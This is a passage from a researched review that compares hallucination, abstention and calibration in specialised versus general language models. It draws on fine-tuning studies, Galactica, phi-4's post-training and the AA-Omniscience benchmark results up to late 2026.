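The models also started at different rates of answering questions about invented terms. Gemma 3 4B answered nine in ten, so its rate could hardly have risen, while Mistral's could have risen or fallen a lot.

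Familiar vocabulary is another possible cause. Most of the invented terms are built from real medical and legal words or parts of them, as in "contempt bonis". If familiarity makes a model less likely to decline, as the studies of known-name features suggest, specialised training could lead the model to treat such phrases as known terms. This would fit the results for SaulLM and BioMistral, but for MedGemma, post-training would have to outweigh the effect of familiarity. Nobody has yet tested these explanations by training the same general model in both ways.

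A different kind of test, red-teaming (deliberately trying to make models fail), gives some support for MedGemma's improvement. In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025), MedGemma did significantly better than Gemma 3 in every category of hallucination, including false medical facts, invented references and faulty reasoning. But medical models had only a small advantage overall. MedGemma and HuatuoGPT, another medical model, had a combined hallucination rate of 64%, compared with 67% for the general models.

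More recent medical models also rely heavily on post-training, so the results for BioMistral may have little bearing on them. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same recipes with extra teacher models specialised in areas such as medical imaging. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes training separate specialists for different kinds of medical task and then combining them, because training one model on everything at once can cause the tasks to interfere with each other. *PhantomBench* did not test either model.

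### Better recognition or more caution

A model could avoid hallucinating about invented terms by declining more questions of every kind. To check for this, *PhantomBench* also tested eight general models on common real terms and entities. Most models declined far more often when the term or entity was invented. But the three best at declining questions about invented ones (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B) also tended to decline more questions about real ones.

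Some of those refusals were reasonable. When models abstained on a common concept, they often treated it as real but replied that the question did not apply, for example because the concept had no particular date or place. Counting every such reply as over-abstention would overstate how common it is.

The researchers did not ask MedGemma, BioMistral or SaulLM about real terms, so it is unclear whether MedGemma became better at recognising invented medical terms or just declines more medical questions. Only the first would make it better at selecting what to answer. The missing test matters less for BioMistral and SaulLM, because they answered more questions about things that do not exist, which is a failure however they respond to real terms.

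The results may also apply to rare real terms. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention rates on invented names correlated at 0.76 with the rates on rare real names and at 0.32 with the rates on common ones. A model that readily explains an invented disease may therefore be more likely to attempt an answer about a rare real one. Some of those answers would be right, so the correlation doesn't show how accurate the model is on rare terms. The comparison left out law because none of the legal terms was rare enough.

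### Fine-tuning on new facts

One reason to specialise a model is to teach it facts it did not learn in pretraining. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested how this affects the model's recall of facts from pretraining.

The researchers first tested which facts Google's PaLM 2-S base model knew. They asked it short factual questions, such as "Where is Benedict located?", using ten prompts with different worked examples. They collected 170 answers to each question and classed the fact as unknown if none of the answers was correct. About 36% of the facts were unknown. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, fine-tuned the base model separately on each set, and tested each resulting model on other questions.

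The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on the test questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Up to this point, the unknown examples did almost no harm, and removing them made little difference. With longer training, the model learned them too, and its accuracy fell.

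A simple formula fits the results well:

accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3*K* − 8.3*U*

Here *K* is the share of the training set made up of known examples that the model has learned, and *U* is the same for unknown examples. If half the training set is unknown and the model learns all of it, the formula predicts that these examples lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points. In the experiment with that mixture, accuracy also fell by 4.2 points, from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% after 50 passes.

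These models answered every question, so lower accuracy meant more false answers. Accuracy also fell on facts that the model had known well, from a peak of 95.6% to 55.8% after long training on unknown facts alone. It fell on types of question absent from the training set too. Replacing the unknown answers in the training set with "I don't know" prevented the loss of accuracy on the questions the model still answered, but it then answered fewer than 60% of all questions.

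If developers stop training early, the model will not have learned most of the new facts, but if they continue, it will make more mistakes on old ones. The experiment covered only one model and short questions and answers, so continued pretraining on whole documents may have a different effect.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. They trained each model on 8,000 facts it knew well and 8,000 it did not know, then tested it on other facts it had known well. In the smallest Qwen model, accuracy on the test facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed high, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the drop.

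The researchers considered three explanations for the loss. Practice at answering questions beyond its knowledge could teach a model to guess, new facts could use up its capacity, or new facts could interfere with similar old ones. To distinguish between these, they taught the model invented facts about two kinds of name. Learning facts such as that a place called "Bergadena" is in Greece caused errors about real cities such as Milan. Learning the same kind of fact about random codes such as "Loc_fcfb42" caused almost no errors, even with a million new facts. This suggests that interference was the main cause, because limited capacity or a general habit of guessing should have caused similar errors when the model learned the codes.

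Interference could be a particular problem in specialist fields, where many drugs, diseases and court cases have similar names, but Kaplan and colleagues did not test this. Their result weakens the idea that a specialised model will hallucinate less because it has fewer facts to store, at least for errors caused by fine-tuning.

Self-distillation greatly reduced the loss of accuracy on old facts. The researchers first trained the model briefly on known facts and kept a frozen copy. They then trained it on all the facts, penalising it when its probabilities moved away from the copy's. The model learned nearly as many new facts as before, but its accuracy on old ones fell by only about 2 points. When the model needed to learn only the task's format, updating just its attention layers also worked. It then learned about 1% of the new facts, and its accuracy on old ones stayed at 93%.

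MedGemma also learned from a teacher's probabilities, though its teachers included a larger model, not just an earlier copy of itself. Training this way might have preserved some of Gemma's original behaviour, but neither study tested that.

### Knowing a name without knowing the thing

Fine-tuning can also fail to teach the new facts properly. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, Porwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 1,260 questions and answers about the Lamini software library. The model got about 82% of the test questions right, but these closely resembled the training questions.

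The researchers then tested its knowledge of 39 functions and settings that were probably new to it. For 23 of them, such as "cancel_job", the name gives away the purpose. For the other 16, such as "test_cache", they judged that it does not. Only the names that passed one test went on to the next:

| Test | Self-explanatory names (23) | Other names (16) |
|---|---|---|
| Describe what it does | 20 | 3 |
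| Name it when given the task | 9 | 0 |
| Pick it out from similar names | 1 | 0 |
| Compare it with a known equivalent | 0 | 0 |

The model had apparently derived many of the descriptions from the names. It could use the new vocabulary in fluent answers but could not identify what most of the less obvious names referred to, and this combination can easily produce convincing hallucinations.

This study is weak evidence about specialised models in general, because the dataset was tiny, the model was small and old, and the researchers updated only about 1% of its parameters. The fine-tuning taught the model little about the new functions, but the researchers gave no scores for the original model on these tests, so the study does not show whether fine-tuning made the model hallucinate more.

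### Medical jargon and overconfidence

A specialised model can also become too sure of its answers. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, Keng and Sun (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical data. In separate tasks using sentences from health records, the models had to choose the correct definition of a medical term from five options and decide whether a word in a sentence was jargon that a layperson was unlikely to understand.

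The general model chose the right definition 76.1% of the time and UltraMedical 74.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The general model did clearly better on the jargon task, scoring 58.8% against 53.1%, although guessing would have scored 50%. UltraMedical tended to label any word in a medical setting as jargon, including "tablet" and "addiction". In 367 of the 368 cases where only the general model was right, UltraMedical had labelled an ordinary word as jargon.

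UltraMedical was also more overconfident on both tasks. Keng and Sun measured calibration but not ranking, so their result does not show that UltraMedical would be worse at choosing which questions to answer.

To find out what fine-tuning had changed, the researchers measured how much each component contributed to each model's answers. Mostly the same components mattered in both models, but UltraMedical relied more on a few that pushed it towards calling a word jargon. Reducing the influence of these components and adjusting the others raised UltraMedical's accuracy on the jargon task from 53.1% to 56.1%. The fine-tuning seems to have strengthened an existing tendency more than it reorganised the model's knowledge.

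Both tasks forced a choice, so neither measured abstention. Mislabelling "tablet" as jargon is a classification error, not an invented medical fact. Keng and Sun acknowledge that UltraMedical's training data and fine-tuning procedure are confounds, so their result does not isolate the effect of medical text. It also covers only one medical model.

### Evidence in favour of medical training

The best case for specialised training comes from tasks in which a model writes from documents it has been given. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models in the Clinic*, tested 11 general and 11 medical models. Three medical experts compared their summaries of 100 hospital stays with summaries by GPT-4, without knowing which model had written which. The scores below are the percentage of summaries that the experts rated at least as good as GPT-4's:

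| Model | Factuality | Completeness | Preference | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 41 | 51 | 62 | 36 |
| Meditron-7B | 63 | 55 | 58 | 64 |
| Mistral 7B | 59 | 58 | 70 | 56 |
| BioMistral 7B | 68 | 47 | 44 | 73 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 65 | 70 | 73 | 63 |
| Meditron-70B | 79 | 72 | 54 | 82 |

In all three pairs, the medical model's summaries were more factual and safer, but the experts liked them less. BioMistral's summaries were also less complete than Mistral's, so it may have avoided some errors by writing less. This explanation doesn't work for the Meditron models, which scored slightly higher than LLaMA-2 on completeness.

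Liu and colleagues also ran a more controlled experiment. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on different kinds of medical data and had the experts judge the new summaries in the same way:

| Fine-tuning data | Factuality | Completeness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 51 | 36 |
| 30,000 patient dialogues | 46 | 38 | 51 |
| 30,000 exam questions | 49 | 42 | 50 |
| 30,000 articles | 53 | 45 | 58 |
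| 30,000 entries from a clinical knowledge base | 58 | 53 | 61 |
| All four (120,000) | 64 | 56 | 75 |

The gain in factuality depended heavily on the kind of data. With the same number of examples, training on the clinical knowledge base improved factuality by 17 points and training on the dialogues improved it by 5. Combining all four kinds of data improved both factuality and completeness, which is good evidence that fine-tuning can reduce false statements without making a model leave more out.

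Some of this improvement may have come from practice at following instructions rather than from learning medicine. In one published example, the original model's instructions to a patient broke down into garbled text. The experiment also didn't include a version fine-tuned on the same number of general examples. The task differs from that of Gekhman and colleagues, whose models answered from memory. Fine-tuning could help a model report a patient's records faithfully but make it less reliable at recalling facts.

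Liu and colleagues also report higher accuracy for medical models. ClinicalCamel, a 70-billion-parameter medical model based on LLaMA-2, scored 68.4% on medical questions from the MMLU exam collection, while LLaMA-2-70B scored 54.0%. But the advantage was less consistent than they claim. Meditron-70B and LLaMA-2-70B scored almost the same on the MedQA licensing questions, and two of the smaller medical models, Huatuo and PMC-LLaMA-7B, scored about 4 points below LLaMA-2-7B.

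### Accuracy when each model gets its own prompt

Small changes to a prompt can alter a model's score, so a prompt chosen for a medical model can make the general model look worse. Jeong and colleagues removed this advantage when they compared ten medical models with the general models they came from. For tests with worked examples, they tried up to 110 combinations of prompt format and examples on each model and used the best one for that model. They counted a difference only if it was statistically significant.

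The table shows how often the medical model was better or worse across all combinations of model pair and dataset. "Medical knowledge" means exam-style questions and questions about research abstracts, and "clinical notes" means questions about patients' records.

| Test | Medical model better | No clear difference | Medical model worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge, no examples | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
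| Medical knowledge, three examples | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Clinical notes, no examples | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes, three examples | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Medical knowledge, after fine-tuning both models | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Clinical notes, after fine-tuning both models | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

Without further fine-tuning, the medical models lost to the general models they were built from more often than they beat them. When Jeong and colleagues instead chose prompts to suit the medical models and ignored statistical significance, the medical models' win rate on medical knowledge questions with no examples in the prompt rose from 9.0% to 74.2%. Developers who evaluate their own medical models this way could easily report an improvement that isn't there.

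Some medical models lost comparisons because they produced irrelevant text or no answer, and the researchers marked a reply wrong if it did not clearly match one answer. When they forced every model to choose one of the listed letters, the share of comparisons that medical models lost on medical knowledge, with no examples in the prompt, fell from 34.8% to 14.6%, and most comparisons were ties. Medical training therefore seems to have had little effect on what these models knew.

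The medical versions showed the clearest benefit after the researchers fine-tuned both models in each pair on each dataset's training questions. They then never did significantly worse than the general models on medical knowledge, but their average advantage was only 1.6 percentage points. The advantage tended to be smaller for medical models built on Llama 3 than on the older Llama 2, perhaps because the general Llama 3 models already contained more medical knowledge.

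General models have also improved enough to overtake older medical ones. In *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 20.8% of medical questions wrongly, compared with 44.6% for BioMistral, 55.7% for Meditron-7B and 57.3% for PMC-LLaMA-7B. The medical models were built from older general models, so these results don't compare a general model with its own specialised version. But a hospital choosing among small models would care more about this gap than about whether BioMistral improved on its base model.

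BioMistral was the only medical model in Jeong and colleagues' study that beat its general counterpart on exam questions testing medical knowledge both with and without examples, and it never did significantly worse on those questions. In *PhantomBench*, however, it declined fewer questions than Mistral did about invented medical terms, which have no answer.

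## Models trained from the start on selected text

A domain-adapted model learns from web text before its specialist training begins. A few developers have instead selected most of the training text from the start, and their models provide a closer test of whether web text is itself a cause of hallucination. Each of these models also differs from general models in ways other than its training text, so they are better treated as case studies than as experiments.

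### Galactica

Meta released Galactica, a language model for science, in November 2022. Its training text contained 106 billion tokens, of which 83% came from 48 million papers (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022, *Galactica*). Most of the rest was code, reference works and scientific databases, and only 1% of the total was filtered web pages. The largest version had 120 billion parameters and was trained on the full collection about four times.

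The developers argued that models trained on unselected text may repeat its misinformation, and that much of this text has little use for science. They pointed out that social media conversations made up half the training text of PaLM, a Google model. They wanted to know whether a model could work with a smaller collection whose contents its developers understood.

Galactica, which was trained mostly on scientific papers, did better than general models on some tests and worse on others. It wrote out 68.2% of 434 well-known equations correctly, compared with 49.0% for a version of GPT-3 and 8.9% for OPT, an open general model with 175 billion parameters. It also beat OPT on 57 mostly non-scientific tasks, by 45.3% to 42.6%. But it scored only 8.0% on a set of biomedical facts, below the 9.7% of BLOOM, another open general model. On high-school biology it scored 69.4%, below the 80.3% of Chinchilla,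 a general model with 70 billion parameters. Taylor and colleagues suspect that a collection made up mostly of papers contains too little basic science, a gap one would expect from choosing only the most expert sources.

TruthfulQA tests more directly whether training on clean text reduces false answers. Its 817 questions cover subjects such as health, law and finance, and many invite a common misconception. The largest Galactica model chose the true answer 26% of the time, compared with 21% for OPT and 19% for BLOOM. Galactica did badly despite its curated training text, so Taylor and colleagues concluded that training data alone does not explain why language models struggle with these questions.

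#### Citations, real and invented

Galactica's developers put special markers around each citation in the training text, with the title of the cited paper between them. A user could then type the opening marker and have the model supply a reference. The table compares its accuracy with that of two search methods:

| Task | Galactica 120B | Word search | Embedding search, tuned for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
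| Name the paper that introduced a machine-learning concept | 51.9% | 30.9% | 27.6% |
| The same for concepts from other fields | 69.1% | 17.3% | 11.8% |
| Supply the missing reference in a passage | 36.6% | 5.3% | 8.2% |

Galactica won easily but was still wrong 31% to 63% of the time. Its errors could also be worse than a search program's, because it generated titles token by token and could produce the title of a paper that didn't exist. A search program can return only papers in its index, so even its wrong answers are real papers.

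Citation accuracy on machine-learning concepts rose from 7.0% for the smallest version, with 125 million parameters, to 51.9% for the largest, with 120 billion, although all versions learned from the same text. This fits Kalai and Vempala's suggestion that models invent references partly because they lack capacity. It also shows that the task takes a lot of capacity, since even the largest version, trained mainly on science, got almost half of these citations wrong.

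Meta opened a public demo on 15 November and withdrew it within three days. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, users found that it made up papers, sometimes crediting them to real researchers, and wrote an encyclopedia-style article on the history of bears in space. In Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It’s Broken and Terrible*, Michael Black, a Max Planck Institute director, complained that its false or biased output "sounded right and authoritative". The demo declined some requests, including ones about racism and AIDS, but these were safety refusals by a content filter.

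The users' examples show that a model trained on a scientific corpus can still make things up, but not how often it does. Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, said a year later in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* that Galactica had hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training, but the article gives no figures to support this. Meta acknowledged in the model's documentation, Hugging Face's *Galactica 120B*, that training on a high-quality academic corpus does not prevent hallucination, especially about less-cited concepts. This is what one would expect from the bound that OpenAI proved for error-free text.

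The demo was also a poor test of the corpus. Ross Taylor, the lead author, wrote in a comment quoted by Willison (2023) that his overstretched team of eight had released "a base model without checks", and that journalists had asked it about topics outside its domain. In *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*, he later told Lambert that the team had raised the temperature to 0.7, which improved the prose but made the citations less accurate. A general base model launched in the same way would probably have invented papers too.

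### BioMedLM and BloombergGPT

Bolton, Venigalla and colleagues (2024), in *BioMedLM*, used narrower training data than Meta, training a model only on PubMed abstracts and articles. It has just 2.7 billion parameters. They argue for it on the grounds that the largest models are expensive to run, learn from undisclosed sources and require users to send their data over the internet.

Its scores on two sets of multiple-choice medical questions can be set beside those that Taylor and colleagues collected for larger models:

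| Model | Parameters | Training text | MedMCQA | Medical genetics (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMedLM | 2.7 billion | PubMed | 57.3% | 69.0% |
| Galactica | 120 billion | Science | 52.9% | 68.0% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | General | – | 69.0% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | General | – | 69.0% |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | General | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| OPT | 175 billion | General | 29.6% | 35.0% |

The specialised models look far better than BLOOM and OPT, but they have no advantage over Chinchilla and Gopher in genetics, though BioMedLM matched those two at a small fraction of their size. Task-specific training also explains some of the gap on MedMCQA. BioMedLM was fine-tuned before it was scored, and Galactica's training text included MedMCQA's training questions, whereas BLOOM and OPT saw five examples in the prompt. By the time Bolton and colleagues published their paper, they were describing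 the biomedical results of GPT-4, a general model, as impressive.

*BloombergGPT* (2023) presents a compromise, a model trained on about half financial and half general text. It has roughly 50 billion parameters, and *FinGPT* (2023) puts the cost of training it at $2.67 million. The developers tested it on five public financial tasks, 12 internal ones and 42 general ones, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Integrating Large Language Models with Knowledge-Based Methods* (2025). *FinGPT* reports that the model beat earlier ones by a wide margin on tasks such as judging the sentiment of financial text and picking out names.

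A model can do well at this work and still invent a company's earnings. Bloomberg has not released the model, so outside researchers can't compare it with newer general models or check how often it makes things up. *FinGPT* also notes that financial knowledge goes out of date quickly and that retraining is expensive. Even a model trained on carefully chosen text may present last year's facts as current once it is out of date.

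### Textbook-like text and the phi models

Microsoft trains its phi models on synthetic text, written by other language models, in place of much of the usual web text. For phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (*Phi-4 Technical Report*, 2024) had models turn passages from web pages, books and code into exercises, discussions and step-by-step reasoning. Such synthetic text made up 40% of the training mixture. The rest was 15% rewritten web pages, 15% filtered web pages, 20% code, and 10% text from sources such as academic papers and books.

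Phi-4 was trained on less web text than most models, but many of the passages used to produce its synthetic text came from the web. Its teacher was GPT-4o, a general-purpose model.

To choose the mixture, Abdin and colleagues trained trial models on 1 trillion tokens each, keeping a quarter of the text the same and varying the rest. The table shows how many percentage points each trial mixture scored above or below the one they chose. MATH is a set of competition problems.

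| Source of the other three quarters | TriviaQA | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text | −3.0 | +4.0 | +3.3 |
| Synthetic text and rewritten web pages | −3.7 | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| Synthetic text and filtered web pages | +6.9 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| All three in equal shares | +3.3 | −5.4 | −3.3 |

These runs come closer to a controlled experiment on training text than any comparison of released models. Adding filtered web pages to the synthetic text raised the TriviaQA score by almost 10 points and lowered the mathematics score by almost 5. In a separate trial, a model with 13 billion parameters and no web text scored 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA than the earlier phi-3, which was trained on both web and synthetic text. When rewritten web pages made up half of its training text, the model scored 7.7 points lower than phi-3. Abdin and colleagues observed more hallucination in models trained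 only on synthetic text, but they do not give a rate.

This is evidence against the idea that training on less web text reduces false statements, at least for general knowledge. The web pages contained facts that the exercises left out. A medical collection that covered its field thoroughly might not have this problem with medical questions, but the trials did not test that.

### How phi-4 learned to decline

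The finished phi-4 beats GPT-4o on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, by 56.1% to 50.6%. On SimpleQA, which sorts replies into correct, incorrect and not attempted according to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, it scores 3.0, compared with 7.6 for phi-3 and 39.4 for GPT-4o. The score is an F1 score, which combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly:

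F1 = 2 × right answers / (all questions + questions attempted).

A score of 3.0% means phi-4 answered between 1.5% and 3% of the questions correctly, depending on how many it attempted. Its factual recall is therefore very poor, but the score does not show whether it guessed at the rest or declined to answer.

Without special training it guessed. Abdin and colleagues found that phi-4 would almost never admit ignorance, and would invent a plausible answer even when asked for the 297th highest ranked tennis player. They changed this in post-training:

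1. They put trivia questions to phi-4 several times each to estimate how often it was right.
2. GPT-4o wrote a correct answer and a refusal for each question. It also wrote an unanswerable variant, for example by replacing Amelia Earhart with an unknown "Edgar Greenwood" in a question about crossing the Atlantic, and a refusal to go with it.
3. In supervised fine-tuning, phi-4 practised answering the questions it usually got right. It practised declining the ones it usually got wrong and all the unanswerable variants.
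4. In preference training, which teaches a model to favour one reply over another, they ranked a correct answer above a refusal if phi-4 was sometimes right, and a refusal above a wrong answer if it was sometimes wrong.

The method resembles R-Tuning but adds unanswerable questions. It needed little data. Examples of declining to answer, together with safety examples, made up about 1% of the pairs in the first round of preference training and 5% in the second.

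As post-training went on, phi-4 attempted fewer and fewer SimpleQA questions. Its F1 score also fell. The base model had scored above the 5.4 of Qwen 2.5 14B, a general model of the same size, but phi-4 scored 3.7 after supervised fine-tuning and 3.0 at the end. Abdin and colleagues consider the final behaviour better despite the lower score, and give a hypothetical example to explain why. The last three rows follow from their figures:

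| | Always guesses | Usually declines |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 6% | 3% |
| Wrong | 94% | 3% |
| Declined | 0% | 94% |
| F1 | 6.0% | 5.7% |
| Selective risk | 94% | 50% |
| Right minus wrong | −88 | 0 |

The second model gives half as many right answers and about a thirtieth as many wrong ones, yet F1 rates it slightly lower.

Phi-4's pretraining text therefore largely determined how many obscure facts it could recall, and post-training determined what it did when it could not recall one. Someone who counted only the finished model's wrong answers might attribute its caution to the textbook-like pretraining text, although the model learned that caution in post-training. The Tülu 3 results support this distinction, because abstention changed between post-training stages while the pretraining stayed the same. Kirichenko and colleagues found consistent results at 70 billion parameters.

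After post-training, phi-4 still sometimes makes up a biography when asked "Who is X?" about a plausible but unknown name. Abdin and colleagues attribute this to the model's size and expect a search engine to reduce such errors but not eliminate them.

### Other differences between the models

These models differ in many ways besides the kind of text they were trained on. phi-4 has about an eighth as many parameters as Galactica but trained on about 10 trillion tokens, compared with Galactica's 450 billion. Training phi-4 therefore took about 2.6 times as much computation, assuming computation is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens.

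A model's age matters at least as much. In 2022, Galactica scored 20.4% on MATH, more than twice PaLM's score. Two years later, Abdin and colleagues measured 66.3% for Llama 3.3 70B, a general model with far fewer parameters than Galactica. The test conditions differed, but not by enough to explain the gap. A selected-corpus model can therefore beat the general models of its own year and still score far below the newer ones that a hospital or bank could use instead.

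Developers who train models on selected text also tend to change the training method. Galactica's pretraining included hundreds of thousands of example tasks, and Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of these tasks from that of the scientific text. phi-4's training used its synthetic text almost 14 times and its web text about once. In Miao and Kearns's experiments on simple models, this kind of selective repetition reduced hallucination by itself.

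Few models trained on selected text come with any measure of hallucination or abstention, and this is still true of recent ones trained on legal, scientific or openly licensed text. Models trained only on text from before a certain date could provide an unusually clean test of hallucination, because their developers would know that the training text didn't cover later events and could count how often a model invented an account of them.

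## Benchmark results for released models

Testing many finished models on the same questions can measure how much they differ in knowledge and in how often they guess. It can't isolate the effect of one difference between the models, such as their training text. General models vary so widely in both knowledge and guessing that a specialised model can look good or bad depending on which ones researchers compare it with.

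### From SimpleQA to a penalty for errors

SimpleQA's F1 score still rewards many guesses. In the formula given for phi-4, one more answer with probability *p* of being right adds an average of 2*p* to the top of the fraction and 1 to the bottom. It therefore raises a score of *F* only if

*p* > *F*/2.

A model with an F1 score of 40% raises its score by guessing whenever it has a better than 20% chance of being right. This threshold never exceeds 50%, however harmful an error would be.

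SimpleQA's developers also suggested a score that deducts a chosen penalty for each wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues adopted this for *AA-Omniscience*, with a penalty of 1 point. The choice of score changes which of the two OpenAI models compared earlier on SimpleQA ranks higher. o4-mini leads gpt-5-thinking-mini on accuracy (24% to 22%) but trails it on F1 (24% to 30%) and on right answers minus wrong ones (−51 to −4).

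### How AA-Omniscience works

The original *AA-Omniscience* has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; law; health; software engineering; humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. Models answer without consulting outside sources. An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed unclear ones. For example, it revised "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to specify a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

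Jackson and colleagues also tested the questions on models from many companies to make sure the questions were hard enough, so the error rates are much higher than users should expect on everyday questions. Many of the sources come from English-speaking countries, and the researchers acknowledge that GPT-5's wording could favour related models.

The instructions tell the model that admitting it doesn't know is better than giving a wrong answer. They don't state the penalty, so the model can't work out that it should answer only when it is more than 50% confident.

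Another model then grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coke, to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. Some of the grading rules affect what counts as a hallucination:

- A reply that admits ignorance but suggests two possible names counts as not attempted, even if one of the names is right.
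- Giving a software version as "1.5" instead of "1.5.0" counts as incorrect, although few people would call it an invented fact.
- Any refusal counts as not attempted. Unlike *AbstentionBench*, the test doesn't separate safety refusals from abstentions.

If *c* is the number of correct answers, *i* the number of incorrect ones, *p* the number of partly correct ones and *a* the number of questions not attempted, the two main measures are

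net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*).

The net score runs from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate excludes correct answers from its denominator, so it can rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30. Its hallucination rate is 10/40, or 25%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it had declined, it still gets 10 wrong, but its rate doubles to 10/20, or 50%.

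In October 2026, Artificial Analysis cut the test to 3,000 questions in version 1.1. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong. It also changed the grading model. Most models score lower on the new version because the questions are harder, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

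### Knowledge and guessing vary separately

All results in the next table come from the original 6,000 questions. Some figures are calculated from the published ones. Selective risk here leaves out partly correct answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 | 58% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 48% | 5 | 46% |
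| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% | about 0 | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 39% | 88% | 17 | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 49% | 33 | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 86% | 20 | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 22% | 64% | 43 | 25% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 | 26% |

Models with nearly the same accuracy can differ greatly in how often they guess. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model on the leaderboard of Jackson and colleagues, answering 57% of the questions correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, tested earlier in the year, was only 2 percentage points less accurate but gave far fewer wrong answers. Its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, was about as accurate but guessed slightly more often than GPT-5.5.

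Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude Fable 5.1 show that the hallucination rate can be misleading. Fable's rate is almost three times Haiku's, yet the two gave wrong answers to almost the same share of all questions. The rate divides wrong answers by all questions not answered correctly, and Fable answered far more questions correctly, so its denominator was smaller. Haiku declined to answer more often, but 58% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with 26% of Fable's.

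Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions. Its rates of right and wrong answers were each about 1.8 points higher than Fable 5's, so the two models' net scores were level. Fable 5 would be the better choice if a wrong answer did more harm than a right answer did good.

Larger open models tended to answer more factual questions correctly, but they did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, with about one billion parameters, had the lowest rate on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard, at 1%. But a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%, so this figure doesn't show that MiniCPM5-1B could distinguish the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong. A small medical model could achieve a similarly low rate by declining nearly every question, even if its medical training contributed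 nothing.

General models have improved quickly on this test. When it launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the highest score was 4.8, from Claude 4.1 Opus. By September 2026, the highest score on the original questions was 44, from GPT-6 Astra.

### The leading models in late 2026

At the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Fable 5.1 was the most accurate, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Carbon at 11%.

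The published figures are enough to estimate the other results for Carbon and Fable 5.1:

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Declined or partly right | 37% | 10% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69% |
| Selective risk | 7% | 24% |
| Score if an error costs 0.5 points | 56 | 57 |
| Score if an error costs 1 point | 54 | 46 |
| Score if an error costs 3 points | 45 | 2 |

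Fable's rate of right answers was about 9 percentage points higher than Carbon's, and its rate of wrong answers was about 17 points higher. The two models score about the same if each wrong answer loses half a point, a penalty that Jackson and colleagues suggested for a future version of the test. With a 3-point penalty, Carbon scores much higher.

Carbon's lower selective risk doesn't prove that it is better at choosing which questions to answer, because it answered fewer of them. If Fable answered only the 63% of questions on which it was most confident, it would get none wrong with a perfect confidence score, and about 15% of all questions wrong with a score unrelated to correctness. Carbon's 5% is between these two figures.

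Argon's 4% hallucination rate also came with fewer correct answers. Its net score ranked third at best, which means it got at most about 49% of the questions right. Carbon had a higher hallucination rate but also a higher net score, because it answered many more questions correctly.

These standings may already have changed. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked Carbon first on the firm's overall Intelligence Index in late October. By 18 November, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon had all passed it there, according to the firm's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

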